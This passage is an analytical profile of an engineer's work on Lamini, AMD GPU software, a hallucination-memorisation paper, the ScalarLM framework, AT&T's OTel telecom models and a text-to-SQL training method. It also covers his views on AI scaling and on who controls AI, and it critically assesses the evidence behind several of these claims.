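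Lamini's evidence for parity with NVIDIA was narrow. Its engineers measured matrix multiplication at up to 89% of the AMD chip's theoretical peak and memory copying at up to 70%. These figures show that AMD's basic software used the chip well, but they do not compare AMD with NVIDIA. They also come from tests of single operations, which MLPerf's founders had considered insufficient. A time-to-quality test on both companies' chips would have been much better evidence.

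The trade news outlet CRN reported the claim in *LLM Startup Embraces AMD GPUs* and noted that Lamini had run the tests itself. Futurum Group's analysts commented on the claim in *AMD* without testing it. They judged that AMD's chips compared well with NVIDIA's A100 but were "not nearly as powerful" as the newer H100. Their comparison was of hardware, so AMD's software could still have matched CUDA. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later reported that AMD's engineers had complained of lacking stable GPU clusters for developing and testing software, which suggests that AMD's software still needed work.

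AMD donated servers to Lamini, used its software to fine-tune models on AMD's own code, and then invested in the company. In May 2024, Lamini announced that it had raised $25 million over two rounds, led by First Round Capital and Amplify Partners. The other investors included AMD's venture arm, Ng, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy and Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive of Intel the following year. By the time of the announcement, Lamini's software ran on either AMD or NVIDIA GPUs.

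### The hallucination paper

A month later, Lamini published its main research paper, *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024). A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Companies often try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. Li, Consul and colleagues argued that a model could instead memorise important facts exactly. Diamos is the last of the paper's 12 authors, who also include Zhou and Naila Farooqui, his former colleague from Georgia Tech.

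Li and colleagues adapted a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others, who had tested whether neural networks could memorise random labels. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and replaced the answers with random 32-character strings. They froze the main weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained adapters on these questions for 100 epochs. They also trained a version on the true answers. In both cases, the training loss (the model's error on the examples it is learning) fell almost to zero.

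The model that had learned random strings still gave sensible answers to most unrelated questions, such as that cats should drink water and that all mammals are vertebrates. When asked which tower of the Golden Gate Bridge a certain climber had scaled and when, it gave the correct tower, but then a random string where the other version gave May 1981. Li and colleagues concluded that a model can memorise exact facts without losing its general abilities, and that ordinary benchmarks do not show whether it has done so.

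They blamed hallucinations on the usual practice of training large models with a single pass through as much text as possible. That practice follows from scaling laws, including those in Diamos's own Baidu paper. It left Llama 2 with a loss of about 1.75, which corresponds to giving the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 17%. They argued that a model at that level often picks something similar to the right answer. However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, much of which has no single right continuation, so it doesn't measure how reliably the model reproduces any particular fact.

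A hundred passes would cost far too much. Li and colleagues estimated that training a 400-billion-parameter model this way would occupy 350,000 AMD GPUs for about three months and use $68 million of electricity. They put the total at 3.43 × 10²⁴ operations, but this must be a mistake, since 350,000 GPUs would finish that many operations within hours. The rest of the estimate implies about a thousand times as many.

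They designed Lamini-1, a "mixture of memory experts", to need less computation. It adds a large store of small adapters, called experts, to a frozen language model. For each question, a selection mechanism picks a few experts, for example 32 out of a million, and training changes only those until the model reproduces the answer. The selection mechanism trains for about one epoch and then stays fixed, so that the same question always leads to the same experts. The finished model loads only the experts it needs to answer a question, so a larger store does not make it much slower.

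Lamini-1's training loss also fell almost to zero on both true and random answers. But Li and colleagues published no hallucination rate for it and no controlled comparison with RAG. Lamini had earlier reported that one unnamed customer matched product codes correctly 88% of the time with Lamini's method, memory tuning, and 1% of the time with RAG. Outsiders could not check this, and product codes suit the method unusually well because each has one exact answer that seldom changes.

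The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title. They show that a model can memorize chosen facts, but not that too little training is the main cause of hallucinations. Neither version had trained on a sample question about whether men and women have the same number of ribs, and both got it wrong, including the one trained on true answers to other questions. Li and colleagues accepted part of this limit, describing their result as removing "specific targeted hallucinations through additional training".

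### The break-up

Diamos left Lamini in 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, which CRN cited in *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*. The hallucination paper still listed him at Lamini in June, so he probably left in the second half of the year, within months of the funding announcement.

In June 2025, Zhou announced that she and several Lamini employees were joining AMD, where she became vice president of AI. An AMD spokesperson told CRN that the company had hired them but had not acquired the team. Neither Zhou nor AMD said what would happen to Lamini. A later conference biography, HumanX's *Sharon Zhou*, uses the past tense for her role as Lamini's founder and chief executive.

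## Where does he work now, and what does he say about the future of AI?

Like Zhou, his co-founder at Lamini, Diamos has worked for AMD. He was a Fellow there, a senior engineering rank, but MWC Barcelona gives no dates. He probably held the post at some point between leaving Lamini in 2024 and October 2025, when he published research on RelationalAI's website, but no public record seems to confirm this.

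MWC Barcelona lists Diamos at RelationalAI, which sells software that organises a company's data so that AI systems can reason about it. But he appears in the speaker list for TensorWave's *Beyond Summit* on 8 April 2026 under TensorWave, as co-founder and architect of ScalarLM. TensorWave is a cloud company that rents out AMD GPUs. AMD and the investment firm Magnetar led a $350 million funding round for it in June 2026 (Dina, *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival*, 2026).

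In July 2026, TensorWave advertised a talk by Diamos at AMD's annual conference. The notice, in *Acceleration Built For Smarter Spend*, calls him the architect of ScalarLM and doesn't name an employer. AT&T and its partners released a telecom model at the same conference. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *OTel-2.0-LLM-31B-IT*, lists him under MLCommons, next to David Kanter. MLCommons is his most recent known affiliation. He may have changed jobs twice in a few months, or had one job and several collaborations. None of these organisations appears to have announced a move.

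### ScalarLM

By April 2025, Diamos had spent three years building language model software for AMD's GPUs, starting at Lamini, and ScalarLM came out of that work. TensorWave announced version 0.5 on 2 February 2025 in Medick's *Introducing ScalarLM v0.5* (2025). Diamos presented it two months later in a talk transcribed in TensorWave's *ScalarLM* (2025).

ScalarLM combines three existing open-source tools. Megatron-core, from NVIDIA, trains large models across many GPUs. Hugging Face's library supplies the models, and vLLM runs finished models and answers many requests at once. Megatron-core did not run easily on AMD hardware, so ScalarLM uses a version that developers had ported to AMD.

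Companies usually train a model with one set of software and serve it with another, because a chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it. Diamos combined the two because of reasoning models such as R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. Developers train these models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, so inference has to come before training. In ScalarLM, the loop works like this:

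1. A program sends a question to the inference engine, through the same kind of interface that OpenAI's customers use.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. The program checks whether the answer is right.
4. It sends the attempt to ScalarLM's training side. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts the weights.
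5. The inference engine starts serving the updated model, and the program sends the next question.

With separate systems, developers would have to move the new weights across after every update. This would be slow, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Diamos called ScalarLM the first framework to combine high-performance training and inference, and doubted that NVIDIA users had an equivalent. The open-source project OpenRLHF had already paired vLLM with a training engine in 2024, so his claim is true only in a narrower sense. ScalarLM's support for AMD was more distinctive, since its standard version ran on AMD's chips without a separate build.

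In the talk he showed it training a 70-billion-parameter model on one server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, and said a model of about 400 billion parameters would also fit. The server has about 1,500 gigabytes of GPU memory, and 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Ordinary training also stores several other numbers for every weight, which would not fit, so he probably meant training small adapters on a frozen model, as Lamini had done.

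ScalarLM now runs on both AMD and NVIDIA hardware. GPU Ocelot had the same aim, but ScalarLM can build on tools such as PyTorch that already have versions for each company's chips.

Two companies present the software as theirs. An AT&T executive credited it to RelationalAI in March 2026, but TensorWave described it as its own platform that July in SiliconANGLE's *Full-stack AI competition shifts from components to platforms* (2026). RelationalAI's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer*, a job advertisement, says that both companies maintain it. Ownership matters less than usual because the project uses the CC0 licence, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so anyone can use, change or sell the code.

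### The telecom models

ScalarLM's largest documented use is in telecommunications. On 2 March 2026, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, launched Open Telco AI, a project to build models specialized in phone networks (GSMA, 2026). AMD and TensorWave provided computing power, and AT&T contributed a family of 30 models called OTel.

*OTel* (Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) describes the models. Diamos is the seventh author, which suggests a supporting role, most likely through ScalarLM. A later paper, *OTel* (2026), lists 16 language models and 10 embedding models, which leaves four rerankers. The language models range from 270 million to 32 billion parameters and are based on open models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and others.

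The three types work together as a form of retrieval-augmented generation, the method that Lamini had hoped to replace for important facts. An embedding model turns a question and thousands of passages from technical standards into lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker sorts these by relevance. The language model then writes an answer from the best ones, or declines to answer if they do not contain the information.

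The Hugging Face documentation for two of the models, *OTel-LLM-24B-IT* and *OTel-Embedding-34M*, lists ScalarLM as the training framework. Both give the same recipe, which also includes settings for rerankers, so ScalarLM was probably used to train the whole family. Training ran on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and updated every weight instead of adding adapters.

The gains were modest. The 24-billion-parameter model answered 79.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for the model it started from. Across the main language models, the improvement ranged from 3.7 to 10.0 percentage points, and the best score was 88.2%. The test questions came from the same data set as the training questions, another AI model, GPT-4o mini, marked the answers, and the models received the relevant passages with each question. According to the documentation, the results should not be treated as an independent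 benchmark.

In SiliconANGLE's *Telco-specific AI models rise as operators confront limits of frontier LLMs* (2026), Mark Austin of AT&T claimed that the 30 OTel models were better than the leading general models, "sometimes a lot better", and that the general models answered telecom questions correctly only 60–70% of the time. The published gains don't test that comparison, because they measure each OTel model against its own starting point.

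Red Hat, a software company that worked on the project, counts nearly 30 million downloads of the first OTel models. The 24-billion-parameter model can account for only a few of these, since its page showed 44 downloads in a month. The counts include automated downloads, so they do not show how many operators use the models.

OTel 2.0, a 31-billion-parameter model, followed in July 2026. AT&T trained it on about 440 billion tokens, compared with about one billion for the first family. Powell writes in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that it reached the top of the project's own leaderboard. It is uncertain whether AT&T used ScalarLM to train it. The model's documentation credits Diamos as a contributor but doesn't mention ScalarLM, and neither do the accounts from the GSMA, Red Hat and AMD.

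### Superalignment

In his April 2025 talk, Diamos used the word "superalignment" for a new kind of model that reasons first and then learns from the result, as in the ScalarLM loop. OpenAI had used the word in 2023 for a different idea, the problem of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Six months after the talk, Diamos and his former Lamini colleague Naila Farooqui applied his idea to databases.

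Diamos and Farooqui (2025), in *Introducing Superalignment for Relational Databases*, set out to answer questions in ordinary English by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. This is difficult because a company's database can have over 1,000 columns, often with unhelpful names. If a column called *st* contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a model cannot tell from the name whether they stand for a status, a store or a state. It has to run queries and look at the results. Superalignment does this searching in advance and trains a model on what it finds:

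1. Software summarises the data in each column, removes duplicate descriptions of tables, and picks out the tables and columns that matter for a question.
2. A large "teacher" model writes a query, runs it, reads the result and tries again, producing many candidates.
3. The system selects a final query, using a method that Diamos and Farooqui call query consistency.
4. A "student" model, which can be much smaller, trains on the teacher's reasoning, its attempts and the final query.
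5. The training data also include general material drawn from a large model, so that the student does not lose its other abilities.

The training changes adapters that extend Lamini's "memory experts". For one benchmark, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. AT&T helped develop the steps for preparing the data and choosing queries, and AMD and TensorWave supplied the GPUs.

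For one question about a cryptocurrency database, the teacher explored more than 180 candidate queries at about five minutes each, which took over 15 hours. The trained student wrote the correct query within seconds. But it had trained on the results of that search, so this shows only that it could recall a solution, which is much easier than finding one. The search is worthwhile only if people ask the same question again or if the student can apply what it learned to other questions.

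Diamos and Farooqui report that students generalise better. Their evidence is a chart covering one database about university courses, which shows that the trained model got more queries right on its first try and after ten tries. They do not make clear whether the training data included any of those questions.

They reported these scores on two public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | System | Correct |
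|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0 Snow | Superalignment, with Qwen3 | 64.35% |
| Spider 2.0 Snow | Next best entry at the time | 61.24% |
| BIRD development set | Superalignment, with Llama 3.3 | 93.40% |
| BIRD development set | Best other entry | 76.14% |
| BIRD development set | Llama 3.3 alone | 56.68% |
| BIRD test set | People | 92.96% |

The Spider comparison is the fairer of the two because both systems were tested on the same 547 problems. The lead was about 17 problems, which was enough for first place in October 2025. None of today's leading models had been released by then, so the result doesn't show the current ranking.

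The BIRD result is much harder to interpret. Diamos and Farooqui called it "superhuman", but they compared their system's score on the development set with a human score on the test set, which has different questions. They acknowledged this in a footnote, and noted that most systems do better on the test set than on the development set. However, the development set's answers are public, so developers can adjust a system until it does well there, while BIRD's organisers keep the test answers private. Diamos and Farooqui gave no test score for their own system.

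They also did not explain how the system judged its candidates. Their chart shows accuracy on BIRD rising as the system judged more candidates, so much of the gain over plain Llama may have come from the search rather than from training the student. If so, the high accuracy and the fast answers come from different parts of the method, and a user might not get both at once. Testing the student alone on new questions would show whether this is the case.

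RelationalAI has since adopted the word "superalignment" for its own products, describing it as a breakthrough that lets models learn from a company's private data. In March 2026 its chief executive, Molham Aref, said RelationalAI was close to being able to point software at a company's data and get back a model that understood it.

### Will scaling continue?

Diamos's main forecast has stayed the same since at least 2023. In *Building Your Own LLM*, a Brave podcast interview dated 6 December 2023 (The Brave Marketer, 2023), he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors per chip. He said nothing known about scaling laws implied they would stop. He also expected models to gain new abilities as they grew. A colleague at Baidu had asked a language model every day for six months to write a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and in 2018 it succeeded. Diamos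 wasn't impressed at the time, but later saw it as an early sign of the abilities to come.

In the 2024 Nutanix interview, whose transcript is on Connected Social Media, he called scaling a "repeatable recipe for intelligence". He said that with enough data and computation, models would develop many more human abilities and might go beyond them.

The main problem with this argument is that the formula in the 2017 paper predicts errors, such as how badly a model guesses the next word, and has no term for planning, reasoning or writing software. Those abilities did improve as errors fell, but the formula does not predict when the next one will appear. As Lang noted in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, people who say that scaling is breaking down may mean different things. The error might stop falling as predicted, it might fall without making the model more useful, or the model might improve too slowly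 to be worth the cost. Cost is a serious concern for language, where error fell most slowly in the Baidu tests.

Models have become far more capable since 2023, so his forecast has held up so far. But developers also added the kind of reasoning training that R1 made famous to the training recipe. The progress of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports his optimism more than the original recipe.

He was also confident that computers would keep getting faster, because designers had only recently begun to build chips for neural networks. His example was the tensor core, a GPU circuit for multiplying matrices. He said Baidu had worked on it with NVIDIA and that it had made the work eight times more efficient. Some of these gains can't continue for long, though. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers saves a lot, as does moving to 8-bit, but few bits are left to remove after that.

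By April 2025 he was predicting methods that would "scale faster than scaling laws". He thought the extra memory on new GPUs would allow much larger networks, and that models like R1 would learn more from the same resources. He said that if progress continued for ten years, AI would write complete system software, develop drugs and build autopilots.

His earlier work gives a reason for doubt. In the Baidu tests, better network designs hardly changed the exponent, the rate at which error falls with more data. A new method would need a steeper exponent to beat scaling laws in the long run. Diamos and Farooqui wrote that superalignment offers "a straight shot to superhuman intelligence", but they published neither an exponent for it nor a comparison with using the same computation on a larger model. Their method also needs something to check answers against, and while a database returns a result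 within minutes, a new drug takes years to test.

In 2023 Diamos said it was the best time for software engineers to enter AI, because the models were ready and only the surrounding software was missing. Less than a year and a half later, he undercut that advice by predicting that AI would write that kind of software too.

### Who should control AI?

In the same 2023 interview he said he was "pretty scared" about AI, though not about "evil killer robots". His main fear was that a small group of insiders would train the best model on everyone's data and keep control of it. He compared this to a dictatorship and said it would be wrong however responsible those people were. He thought the US government did not see the danger and might even help bring it about. He said policymakers should be very sceptical of "anybody like me" who asked for such control.

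When the host asked about government action on AI, Diamos agreed that powerful technology reaching the wrong people was a real problem. He mentioned spammers and hackers, but worried more about hostile countries and would-be monopolists, since running large models took a lot of computing power. He did not propose any particular law.

The warning suited his business, because Lamini sold companies the means to train their own models. In the interview, he also told company executives to be "deathly afraid" of losing their data to someone else's models. His business interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to look at the evidence separately.

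The OTel models provide some evidence against the idea that insiders will corner the market. AT&T could build them because several large developers had released open models, and according to Austin some are small enough to run on a phone. This also weakens Diamos's argument that the need for computing power would hold back people with few resources. But AT&T depended on those developers, and they could stop releasing open models.

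Diamos hopes AI will be available to everybody. He told Nutanix that computing can give people "magical abilities, like superpowers", and that he would like everyone to have them. He traces the feeling to his childhood in Carefree, Arizona, where he had little to do except work out how to use the old machines that his mother, a database administrator at IBM, had saved from the dumpster. Anyone can download ScalarLM for free, which fits this hope, but the hardware is still expensive. Just preparing the data for OTel 2.0 took about 530 GPUs.
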